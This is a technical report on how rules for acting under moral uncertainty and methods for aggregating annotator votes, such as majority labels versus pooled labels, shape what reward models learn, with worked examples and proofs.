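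My Favourite Option and Borda fail in the same way, because both recommend the risky option each time. My Favourite Option does so because the risky option has a 1/2 + e chance of being right. In the version of Borda that Gustafsson uses, an option gains a point for every option a theory ranks below it and loses a point for every option the theory ranks above it, with the points weighted by credence in that theory. The risky option therefore scores (1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) = 2e, and the safe option scores −2e.

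This happens because each choice involves only two options and two theories that rank them in opposite ways. A rule that can't compare stakes across theories can use only the slight difference in credence, so it is hard to see what it could recommend except following the more probable theory. If the rule also ignores options that are no longer available, it has to recommend the same thing after either result, and the agent ends up with the worse plan.

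The argument works only if each theory measures how much better one option is than another, so it doesn't apply to theories that only rank options. My Favourite Theory seemed most useful for those theories.

Majority voting on separate items can produce a comparable loss. Suppose two groups of annotators disagree throughout a dataset, and each has the majority on some items because the panels vary. On every item, the majority's favourite answer is worth 5 to the majority and 1 to the minority, and a compromise is worth 4 to both, with each group using its own scale. If the first group has the majority on 60% of the items, it averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the second averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Both groups would have averaged 4 if the developer had always ranked the compromise first.

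To reach this conclusion, we need to know how strongly each group prefers some answers to others, which plain orderings don't show. We don't need to compare the strength of one group's preferences with the other's. The result also depends on both groups losing fairly often, because a group that wins more than 75% of the items does better under majority voting than under the compromise.

### Expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism

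The main rival to My Favourite Theory treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Each theory assigns every option a number, called its choiceworthiness, and the agent maximises the average of these numbers weighted by credence:

$$E(a) = \sum_i p_i\, \text{CW}_i(a)$$

Here pᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory. This formula gave the figure of 3.4 in the stakes example. The rule needs an exchange rate between theories, but Gustafsson points out that any fixed rate, even an arbitrary one, protects the agent from plans that are worse on every theory.

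For example, let e be 0.1 and let one unit of T₁ count as much as ten units of T₂. The agent then takes the risk if the paper supports T₁ and plays safe if it supports T₂. This plan is worth 4.6 on T₁ and 2.8 on T₂. It is unfair to T₂, but it isn't worse than the safe plan on both theories.

Gustafsson doubts that anyone can justify a particular rate. One proposal is that all moral theories measure value on a single universal scale. He replies that there could then be two versions of utilitarianism that agree about every choice, although everything matters twice as much on one as on the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer either version, so the credence we give each, rather than the rate, would be arbitrary. He concludes that maximising expected value might still be the best approach available. The other possibility he mentions is that being uncertain between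 moral theories is irrational.

Critics also object that a theory with very little credence can dominate the sum if it assigns large enough numbers, a problem known as fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one person in immediate danger, and the left-hand room contains either four people or nobody, with equal probability. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a deontological theory, which is based on duties rather than consequences.

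| Room | Utilitarian value (99%) | Deontological value (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory in which it has 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove more generally that a theory can determine the result, however small its credence, if its stakes are high enough.

They propose two alternatives. One is a trimmed mean, which removes the most extreme evaluations of each option, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the share is 10%, the deontological theory drops out and the robot goes left. The other ranks options by their median evaluation, which no low-credence theory can dominate. But if one theory has more than half the credence, even 51%, the median is always that theory's evaluation, however much is at stake on the others.

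Szabo and colleagues interpret credence as the degree to which a society supports a theory, so their results apply fairly directly to groups of people. Annotation projects already have some protection from fanaticism, because a rating scale limits how strong a preference each annotator can express. If 99 annotators rate A as slightly better (1 point each) and one rates B as much better (3 points), A leads by 99 points to 3. Filtering outliers, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, goes further and resembles trimming, though it can also remove a justified objection.

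### Borda and the moral parliament

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill proposed the credence-weighted Borda rule. If we treat shares of annotators as credences in the three-bloc example, B scores 0.5, C scores −0.1 and A scores −0.4, the same order as in the ordinary Borda count. The rule reaches this compromise without an exchange rate. With only two options, however, it is the same as a majority vote, so it makes no difference to a developer who collects a single comparison per prompt.

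A defender of Borda could try to avoid Gustafsson's argument by scoring each option against every possible option instead of only the two available. Gustafsson replies that there seem to be infinitely many possible options, in which case most scores would be infinity minus infinity. Scoring whole plans from the start does avoid the bad plan in his example, but the right choice then depends on options the agent can no longer take.

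The parliamentary approach replaces the formula with an imagined negotiation. Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in a parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group of delegates could win such a lottery, so a larger group has a reason to offer it a compromise. After the vote, the agent takes the option with the most votes instead of running the lottery.

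Newberry and Ord compare the rules using Kira, who is choosing dinner. The table shows which dishes each of her theories permits.

| Dish | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Pork is forbidden (20%) | Total credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

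My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie and My Favourite Option recommends the linguine. Newberry and Ord think both expected choiceworthiness and the parliament would probably recommend the curry, which has the least support but no theory strongly opposes. They acknowledge that the example doesn't contain enough information to prove this.

The parliament may also be better at finding compromises. Suppose three options are worth 10, 1 and 5 on T₁, and 1, 10 and 5 on T₂. The third option is tolerable on both theories, but maximising expected choiceworthiness never selects it, whatever the agent's credences and the exchange rate. With equal weights, for instance, each extreme option scores 5.5 and the compromise scores 5. Delegates who feared ending up with their worst option might well agree on the compromise.

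However, the parliament can make cyclic choices, as My Favourite Option can, and a series of separate votes can produce a worse overall result than another series would have. Newberry and Ord say that this problem disappears if the parliament decides everything in one session, but such a decision would be too complicated to give practical guidance. They think some inconsistency is almost unavoidable if a method is to avoid fanaticism.

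Each rule leaves at least one of these problems unsolved:

| Rule | Needs a common unit of value | Depends on how the agent groups theories | Separate choices can go in a circle | Can require a plan that is worse on every theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| My Favourite Option | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | No | No | Yes, if choices come in pairs | Yes |
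| Expected choiceworthiness | Yes | No | No | No, if the exchange rate is fixed |
| Parliament | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless it decides everything together |

Newberry and Ord call My Favourite Theory a "tyranny of the plurality" because it gives absolute power to the largest party in their parliament. A developer can roughly reproduce their lottery in annotation by keeping one annotator's label at random. Each side's chance then equals its share, so a 60–40 split produces the minority's label 40% of the time. But annotators usually judge alone, without bargaining, so the random choice gives them no reason to look for a compromise.

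### Putting the rules into learning agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman turned two rules of this kind into training methods. They trained software agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes and harms somebody else. Each agent's credence was split between utilitarianism, which counted all harms, and a deontological theory, which gave most weight to harms the agent caused.

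In the "Nash voting" method, each theory has a budget of votes to cast for or against actions. Votes count in proportion to the theory's credence, and training treats the theories as competing players. In the simplest trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Both theories had only one decision to influence and cast all their votes on it, so the votes did not reflect the stakes. When the agents faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, they became somewhat sensitive to the stakes in the first, because it was worth saving votes for later.

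Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a case with a compromise option. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 under utilitarianism, −4 under deontology), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 under utilitarianism, −1 under deontology), or let it hit everyone on the main track (minus the number of people there under utilitarianism, 0 under deontology). Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never led to the compromise of diverting the trolley. It led to the option favoured by the theory with more credence, just as majority voting gives a 51% bloc its first choice.

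Their other method, "variance voting", rescales each theory's values to the same average variance, then adds them, weighted by credence. It responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were close. But its decisions changed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that no one following either theory would press.

Suppose an agent faces a single decision, with five people on the main track and one on the side track. Utilitarianism values switching tracks at −1 and doing nothing at −5, and deontology values them at −1 and 0. If each theory's values are rescaled to have the same variance across these two options, the agent switches when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Now add the button, which utilitarianism values at −300 and deontology at −10. The required credence rises to about 89%, because −300 is so extreme that rescaling shrinks the gap between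 utilitarianism's other two values much more than the gap between deontology's. The trained agents averaged the variance over many situations, but the button still changed many of their decisions from switching to doing nothing. A project that rescales each annotator's ratings to the same spread could see a similar effect if one of the sampled answers is terrible.

These experiments used toy problems with values that Ecoffet and Lehman chose, so they show how the rules behave but not how well they would work with human feedback. Later, in *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) use the share of people who support each theory as its starting weight, then adjust that weight to suit the situation, and the weights can differ between actions. For instance, a robot might give less weight to utilitarianism when it can't reliably predict an action's consequences.

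Szabo and Modgil prove that letting the theories' weights differ between options can overturn a unanimous preference. In their example, one theory assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and another assigns 4 and 3, so both rank the left room higher. The theories' weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The left room therefore scores 2.2 and the right 2.61, so the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures, and take it as a sign that context matters.

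The result in this example is hard to accept, though. The right room wins largely because the theory that gives high numbers to both rooms has more weight there. Similarly, if a strict annotator rates one answer and a generous annotator rates another, the second can score higher even if both annotators would prefer the first. Having the same people judge both answers prevents this.

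## How voting removes minority orderings

Someone who follows My Favourite Theory still has some credence in the other theories after she acts, and she can reconsider later. A dataset of majority labels keeps no such reserve. Once a developer replaces the annotators' votes with a winner, the losing votes have no influence on anything that follows. (Fitting the preference model and training the language model against it can cause further losses.)

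### Larger panels, fewer minority labels

Suppose 30% of a population prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, and a project asks n people drawn at random to vote on each such comparison. Write q for the minority's share, here 0.3. The chance that k particular panel members prefer the brief answer and the other n − k prefer the detailed one is q^k(1 − q)^(n−k). There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose those k people. For odd n, adding these up over every k that makes a majority, as in the jury theorem, gives the chance that the brief answer becomes the label:

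$$P_n(q) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

With three annotators, the brief answer wins if at least two vote for it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%.

| Annotators per item | Labels that favour the brief answer | Average share for the brief answer in soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 30% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 30% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 30% |
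| 25 | 1.7% | 30% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 30% |

Adding annotators always makes the shrinkage worse. Suppose two people join a panel of n = 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the first n votes split by a single vote. If the brief answer is one vote behind, it wins when both newcomers prefer it, which has a probability of q². If it is one vote ahead, it loses when both reject it, which has a probability of (1 − q)². Multiplying each by the chance of the corresponding one-vote split, and subtracting, gives

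$$P_{n+2}(q) - P_n(q) = -\binom{2m+1}{m}\,(1-2q)\,\big[q(1-q)\big]^{m+1}$$

This is negative whenever q is below one half. Going from one annotator to three lowers the minority's share of labels by 0.4 × 0.21, or 8.4 percentage points. A project that pays for more judgments per item and then takes a vote therefore ends up with fewer minority labels than one that asks one person per item. With soft labels, the extra judgments would only make the recorded share more precise.

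When opinion is nearly even, the minority's share of the labels shrinks slowly as panels grow. A 49% minority gets 48.1% of the labels from panels of five and about 42% from panels of 101. In the two-bloc example, the smaller bloc gets none of the labels on the contested pairs because all 100 annotators vote on every pair, so it never ends up in the majority by chance.

Recruitment can further reduce a minority's influence. If the people who like brief answers are 30% of a model's users but only 10% of its annotators, a panel of five voting by majority chooses the brief answer 0.9% of the time.

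Majority voting is less likely to preserve a whole ordering than a single preference when a different panel judges each pair. Suppose 70% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A. If the same five randomly chosen people judge all three pairs, the labels match the minority's full ordering 16.3% of the time. If a new panel of five judges each pair, the labels match the minority's ordering 0.4% of the time and the majority's 59% of the time. The remaining 41% of label sets match neither group's ordering, and some are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

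### Why nobody can undo the vote

In the three-bloc example, the majority labels are B over A, C over A and B over C. They would be the same if all 100 annotators ranked the answers B, C, A.

This proves that no later step can recover how many people put A first. The three-bloc profile and the unanimous one produce the same majority labels, so any procedure that works from those labels alone must return the same result for both. But 40 people put A first in the three-bloc profile and nobody does in the unanimous one, so no such procedure can report the number correctly for both.

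Each set of labels can come from very many profiles. There are 96,560,646 ways to divide 100 annotators among the six orderings of three answers, but at most 27 sets of majority results, since each of the three pairs can go either way or tie. In this example, the labels show only that between 0 and 49 people ranked A first.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, make a similar point about targets that name one winning answer. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two participants approved of each of two or more answers. A single-winner target keeps only one of these answers and does not distinguish the other accepted answers from rejected ones. Chua and colleagues add that a larger sample would not solve this by itself, because the loss comes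 from how the votes are merged.

A person can accept an answer without thinking it as good as another, so a developer might reasonably keep only the most widely accepted one. But on 44 of the prompts, two or more answers tied for most accepted, so choosing between them was arbitrary.

*SeedBERT* (2022), a paper on labelling emotions, tries to recover the spread of annotators' ratings from a single merged label. This doesn't contradict the proof, because any such method has to rely on other information, such as the content of the item or assumptions about how people interpret it. The result is a prediction of how people would disagree, which may be a good one, rather than a record of how they did.

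Labels on many similar items can also give indirect evidence of a minority. A developer who sees that 16.3% of labels favour brief answers, and knows that each label is the majority vote of a random panel of five, could infer that 30% of people prefer brief answers. This inference only works if opinion splits the same way on every item. The labels would look the same if everyone preferred the brief answer on 16.3% of items and the detailed answer on the rest.

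### Losing every vote, or losing in turn

Suppose 100 annotators vote on ten items, and every vote splits 70–30. The same 30 people might lose all ten votes, or the losses might be spread evenly, so that each annotator loses three votes and wins seven. Both cases produce the same labels and the same vote shares, so even soft labels don't distinguish them. A project can tell the cases apart only if it records which annotator cast each vote.

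A persistent minority is a group that is always outvoted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy. Such groups arise when a society splits into blocs whose members all vote alike. This differs from majority tyranny, because the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well but never agree with it about what good treatment is. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a persistent minority's position violates public equality, because everyone can see that its fundamental interests are being set back. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh concludes that equality sometimes requires institutions that limit majority rule, such as federalism.

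This objection applies more strongly to a model's users than to its paid annotators. It also depends on the subject, since someone who is always outvoted on answer length has much less to complain about than someone who is always outvoted on how a model talks about their religion. A group that keeps being outvoted because it misread the guidelines is not being treated unjustly.

The three-bloc example lies between the two extremes. The 40 annotators who rank A first lose two of the three comparisons, the 35 who rank C first lose one, and the 25 who rank B first lose none.

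### Anscombe's paradox

Even when the minority changes from question to question, majority voting doesn't guarantee that most people win more often than they lose. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised this problem in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976), and Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) illustrate it with five voters and three questions in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. In this report's version of the example, the voters are annotators, and each question is whether the longer of two answers is better.

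| Annotator | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Majority label | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | |

The longer answer wins the vote on all three items, yet three of the five annotators each prefer the shorter answer on two of them. If the project asked all five to choose between this set of labels and its opposite, the opposite would win 3–2.

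The majority labels match as many individual votes as possible, nine out of 15, but the matches are unevenly distributed. Changing the label on item 3 to "No" would reduce the total to eight, but the labels would then match four of the five annotators on two items each and annotator 3 on none. In *The Price of Majority Support*, Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) count someone as supporting a set of labels if it matches at least half of that person's votes. They prove that a developer can always find a set that at least half the annotators support and that agrees with the majority on slightly more than half of the items. In the worst cases, no supported set agrees with the majority on more items than that.

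Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox cannot occur when the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the vote. The paradox requires that more than half of the annotators are each outvoted more than half the time. More than a quarter of all votes cast are then on the losing side, so the winning side averages less than three-quarters. In the example, it averages 60%.

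*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that the paradox also can't occur if every pair of people disagrees on fewer than about 41.4% of the items. Otherwise it is possible, though not necessarily common, unless there are very few voters or items. The example also treats all items as equally important, but annotator 1 may not mind losing twice if she only cares about item 1. In most preference datasets, each person judges only a small share of the items, so a developer would have trouble checking how often anyone loses.

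### Four things a losing vote can be

The numbers so far don't show whether any of the minority orderings were worth keeping. An annotator might be outvoted for at least four reasons.

Some disagreement among annotators is random error, such as pressing the wrong button or skipping a line. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this noise and separates it from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences, which it recommends capturing and analysing.

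Annotators can also give different answers because they read the question differently. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right if the question refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" is right if it refers to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and, at the time, Singapore. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" for cases like this, because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold.

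Annotators may also understand the question the same way but have different values. Two people can agree about what a joke means and who it is about, but disagree about whether a model should tell it.

Finally, the dissenter may know something the others don't. She may recognise a coded insult, or know that two drugs are dangerous together. In Chua and colleagues' study, one answer explained a village proverb as a gentle invitation to join in with local culture rather than a personal insult. Two of the three participants accepted it, but a single-winner target would drop it in favour of more general advice that all three accepted. Such knowledge can be rare in an annotator pool even when it is common among the people affected.

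A defender of majority voting can reply that the whole purpose of the vote is to remove random error. This is partly right. Every annotator makes mistakes, and those in the minority may actually share the majority's preference on most items. If all of the 30% dissent in the first example were error, the fall to 16.3% would be a clear improvement.

A majority vote among five annotators reduces dissent caused by misreadings or by different values or knowledge at the same rate as dissent caused by slips, if each accounts for the same share of votes. The benefit of voting therefore depends on why annotators dissent, which neither vote totals nor an annotator's rate of agreement with the others shows. In *ScenarioSA* (2019), a dataset of conversations labelled for sentiment, one annotator's labels deviated from the others' 31.9% of the time, compared with 10.6% to 16.3% for the other three. That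 annotator could have been careless or better at recognising sarcasm.

### Data that would tell them apart

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes problems caused by error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity, and points out that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different remedies. For the four kinds of losing vote, the useful evidence comes from asking the question again under changed conditions.

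| Reason for the losing vote | Useful data | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The same person's judgment of the same item, some time later | The dissent usually disappears |
| Different reading | Written reasons, and new votes on a more precise question | The reasons address different questions, and the precise wording reduces the split |
| Different value | The same person's votes on many related items, with the wording and facts settled | The dissent persists and follows a pattern |
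| Knowledge only some have | New votes after everyone has the missing information, or an independent check | Some of the majority change their minds |

Repeated judgments have given mixed results. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators judged some of the same images again after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.788 with their own earlier scores, compared with about 0.67 between different annotators. This suggests that some of the differences between annotators were stable.

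*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found the opposite when two annotators rescored 250 texts for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. Much of the original disagreement was therefore not a lasting difference between the two people. The repeat test doesn't show whether they had been careless or had settled on a shared understanding of the scale between the two rounds.

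*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) studied annotators' written explanations for their judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. The explanations showed that annotators often chose different labels because they were judging different parts of the content, so they were in effect answering different questions. On about 13% of items, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently, so even a unanimous vote can conceal different readings. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), on the same kind of task, found that annotators who gave the same category of reason were highly likely to choose the same label.

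Values are harder to isolate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined social media posts that annotators were divided on, between "hateful" and "offensive". Each post had been labelled by three annotators, who chose hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their decision. The paper measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number that at least one highlighted. In 73.1% of pairs who chose different labels, the overlap was at least 0.3, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

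Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these annotators saw the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate. That is plausible, and it counts against many of them being inattentive. But 0.3 is a fairly low cutoff, and two people can highlight the same slur while one of them misses that the writer is quoting it. They might also define "hateful" differently, which would be a difference in how they interpret the word rather than in their values. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could still be one person's mistake.

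A project can test for missing knowledge more directly. If three of five annotators call a phrase harmless, a researcher can explain to them how people use it as an insult and ask them to vote again. Anyone who switches probably lacked this information, unless the researcher pressured them into agreeing. Anyone who understands the explanation and still finds the phrase acceptable is more likely to have different values.

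These checks would be expensive for a whole dataset, but a project could run them on a random sample of the items its annotators disagreed on. If most of the dissent disappeared when people judged the sampled items again, a majority vote on the other disputed items would remove few real preferences. The project could run the checks only if it had kept each annotator's votes.

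## What a reward model learns from majority labels and from pooled labels

A project that has kept each annotator's vote can train on the majority label for each pair of answers, or pool the labels by entering every vote as a separate record. In both cases, fitting the preference model (or reward model) acts as a voting rule over the answers. Under idealised conditions, a model trained on pooled labels ranks the answers by Borda count, which adds up the votes each answer receives across all pairs. A model trained on majority labels ranks them by the Copeland rule, which counts the pairs each answer wins.

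### Matching totals

The idealised conditions are that the project compares every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score. Let s(X, Y) be the share of records in which X beats Y, and let r_X be X's score. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is then proportional to

$$-s(X,Y)\log\sigma(r_X-r_Y)-s(Y,X)\log\sigma(r_Y-r_X)$$

The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), and the two shares add up to 1. The derivative of the pair's loss with respect to r_X therefore simplifies to

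$$\sigma(r_X-r_Y)-s(X,Y)$$

This is the predicted chance that X beats Y minus the recorded share. At the lowest total loss, no small change in r_X can help, so these differences must add up to zero over all of X's rivals:

$$\sum_{Y\neq X}\sigma(r_X-r_Y)=\sum_{Y\neq X}s(X,Y)$$

For each answer, the predicted win chances add up to the same total as the recorded win shares, but the predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

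The totals also determine the ranking. If X has a higher score than Y, it has a better predicted chance than Y of beating any third answer, and a better than even chance of beating Y. X's predicted total is therefore higher than Y's, and so is its recorded total. Answers with equal scores have equal totals.

With pooled labels, an answer's recorded total is its Borda count divided by the number of annotators. With majority labels, every share is either 1 or 0, so the total is the answer's Copeland score, the number of head-to-head contests it wins.

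Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the Borda result for data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was. Xiao and colleagues proved the Copeland result for majority labels.

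### The two blocs again

In the two-bloc example, 51 annotators rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. The table shows what a reward model learns from their votes under each kind of label. Only differences between scores matter, so A's score is set to zero.

| Answer | Total win share, pooled labels | Fitted score, pooled labels | Contests won, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 | 0 | 2 |
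| B | 0.49 + 1.00 = 1.49 | 0.71 | 1 |
| C | 0.49 + 0 = 0.49 | −0.80 | 0 |

A reward model trained on pooled labels ranks B first, while one trained on majority labels ranks A first. The pooled model is wrong about some individual pairs, though. It predicts that 67% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 49% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do. These errors are both 18 points, in opposite directions, so they cancel out in B's total. They occur because the model gives each answer only one score, so B's unanimous win over C also raises the share of annotators predicted to prefer it to A.

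Pooling therefore keeps every vote in the data, but the fitted model can still reverse a majority.

The result also depends on which pairs the project compares. If nobody had compared B with C, a reward model could fit the pooled labels perfectly by scoring A 0.04 above both. Halpern and colleagues therefore define an answer's Borda score as its chance of beating a rival drawn at random from the process that supplies the comparisons. A developer who changes that process can change which answer comes first, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

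Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51 people in the larger bloc falsely ranked C above B, the Borda totals would be 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, so A would win. Under majority labels they don't need to misreport, because A already wins. Copeland can also reward misreporting in other cases. Hired annotators may not care enough about the result to misreport.

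### Why majority labels drive scores apart

With majority labels, A has 2 recorded wins in the two-bloc example. Its predicted number of wins is the sum of two probabilities, each below 1 for any finite scores, so it is always less than 2. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gaps between A's score and the other scores widen.

A hard label on a single pair pushes the winner's lead d upward with strength 1 − σ(d), which is 0.27 at a lead of 1, 0.047 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. The push weakens quickly but never reaches zero. With a pooled 51–49 split, the push is 0.51 − σ(d), which reaches zero at a lead of 0.04.

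The gaps between scores grow without limit like this whenever the answers can be divided into two groups and every comparison between the groups favours the same one. Majority labels without ties or cycles always allow such a division, because the top answer wins all its comparisons. Pooled labels often don't allow one. In the two-bloc example, everyone prefers B to C, but the gap between their scores stays finite because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B.

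The majority labels are the same whether 51 or all 100 of the annotators rank A, B, C, so a reward model trained on them learns the same scores in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the loss may have no minimum, and they add a penalty for large scores, a standard form of regularisation. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, the condition for each answer becomes

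$$\lambda r_X+\sum_{Y\neq X}\sigma(r_X-r_Y)=\sum_{Y\neq X}s(X,Y)$$

The left-hand side still rises with an answer's score, so the ranking is still Borda or Copeland. But the scores are now finite. For the majority labels in the two-bloc example, they depend on λ as follows:

| λ | A's lead over B | Predicted share who prefer A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

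The true share of annotators who prefer the winning response is 51%. Regularisation stops the scores from growing without bound, but it can't restore the margin of the vote, because the majority labels no longer contain it. The model's confidence depends on the developer's choice of λ, the regularisation strength. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

The difference matters even when both kinds of label give the same ranking. In the three-bloc example, both rank the answers B, C, A. Pooled labels put B 0.41 above C and C 0.20 above A, while majority labels with λ = 0.01 make both gaps 3.39.

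Real preference models also share what they learn across prompts, which can limit the runaway lead. In the earlier example, 30% of people preferred brief answers, but only 16.3% of the majority labels from panels of five favoured them. If the model can't predict which items those are, the detailed answer's best-fitting lead is log(0.837/0.163), or about 1.64. The majority labels no longer look unanimous, but this lead is still nearly twice the correct value of 0.85, which pooled labels would give.

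### When ordinary training finds the Condorcet winner

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice when ordinary training, if it follows Borda, can fail to give the top score to a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer by majority. Their explanation is that developers rarely have several votes on the same pair to pool.

They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of answers to a prompt. Different people may judge different pairs, and the judgments may form a cycle, even if they all come from one person. Every recorded share is then 1 or 0, so ordinary training is identical to training on majority labels. Xiao and colleagues prove that if one answer beats all the others in these records, it gets the highest score. If the records form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. (These scores are infinite without a penalty, so the results describe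 the limit of training or a lightly penalised fit.)

However, the "majority" label on each pair is now one person's choice. Suppose a project draws one annotator at random for each pair in the two-bloc example. A beats both rivals only if the annotators drawn for its two pairs both come from the larger bloc, which happens 26% of the time. B always beats C, and beats A 49% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases the records form a cycle, and all three answers get the same score. A is the Condorcet winner among the 100 annotators, but training gives it the top score only about a quarter of the time.

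If the same person judges all three pairs, as when InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers, A comes first 51% of the time and B 49%. The model learns that person's ranking. So the theorem shows that fitting the model preserves a clear result in the records, but it doesn't show that the records reflect what most people want. This makes it a limited explanation of RLHF's success.

Halpern and colleagues, by contrast, write that many prominent projects deliberately take a majority vote and treat the dissenting labels as noise. The two accounts may describe different projects, but the arithmetic is the same because the preference model is trained only on hard labels in both cases.

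For projects with several annotators per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend majority labels. If every annotator supplies a complete ranking, the resulting scores meet four conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, X scores higher (unanimity, also called Pareto optimality).
- If more than half of the annotators rank an answer first, it gets the top score.
- If the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.
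- If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets the top score.

Pooled labels guarantee only unanimity. They violate the other three in the two-bloc example, where A is the first choice of 51 annotators and the Condorcet winner, but B comes first under pooling. Anyone who thinks a majority's first choice should win has a reason to prefer majority labels.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of current training "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring a second annotator. A developer who starts buying several judgments per pair and enters each as a separate record would switch from Copeland to Borda, perhaps without realising it. The main limitation they acknowledge is that their method needs many more annotators and much more data.

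### Matching the shares

A language model can give different people different answers. Xiao and colleagues argue that for generative models, the probability of producing each answer matters more than the ranking. In their example, three voters prefer one answer and two prefer another. A model that always produced the majority's answer would never produce the one that two of the five voters prefer, so they suggest producing the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time.

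Xiao and colleagues convert the fitted scores into probabilities by making each answer's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. With pooled labels, this reproduces the 60–40 split, a property they call preference matching. It also holds for more than two answers if a single set of scores can match every recorded share. Majority labels don't preserve the split, because they push it towards 100–0. The paper's recommendation of majority labels therefore conflicts with its recommendation to match shares, and a developer has to decide which goal is more important.

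Often no single set of scores can match every share. For such cases, Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching. The developer divides the annotators into groups whose preferences a Bradley-Terry model can represent, finds the matching probabilities for each group, and averages them in proportion to the groups' sizes. As a practical approximation, they suggest using the share of annotators who rank each answer first. They prove that ordinary training doesn't always produce these probabilities. The two-bloc example shows how large the difference can be:

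| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Scores from pooled labels | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| Scores from majority labels, λ = 0.01 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |

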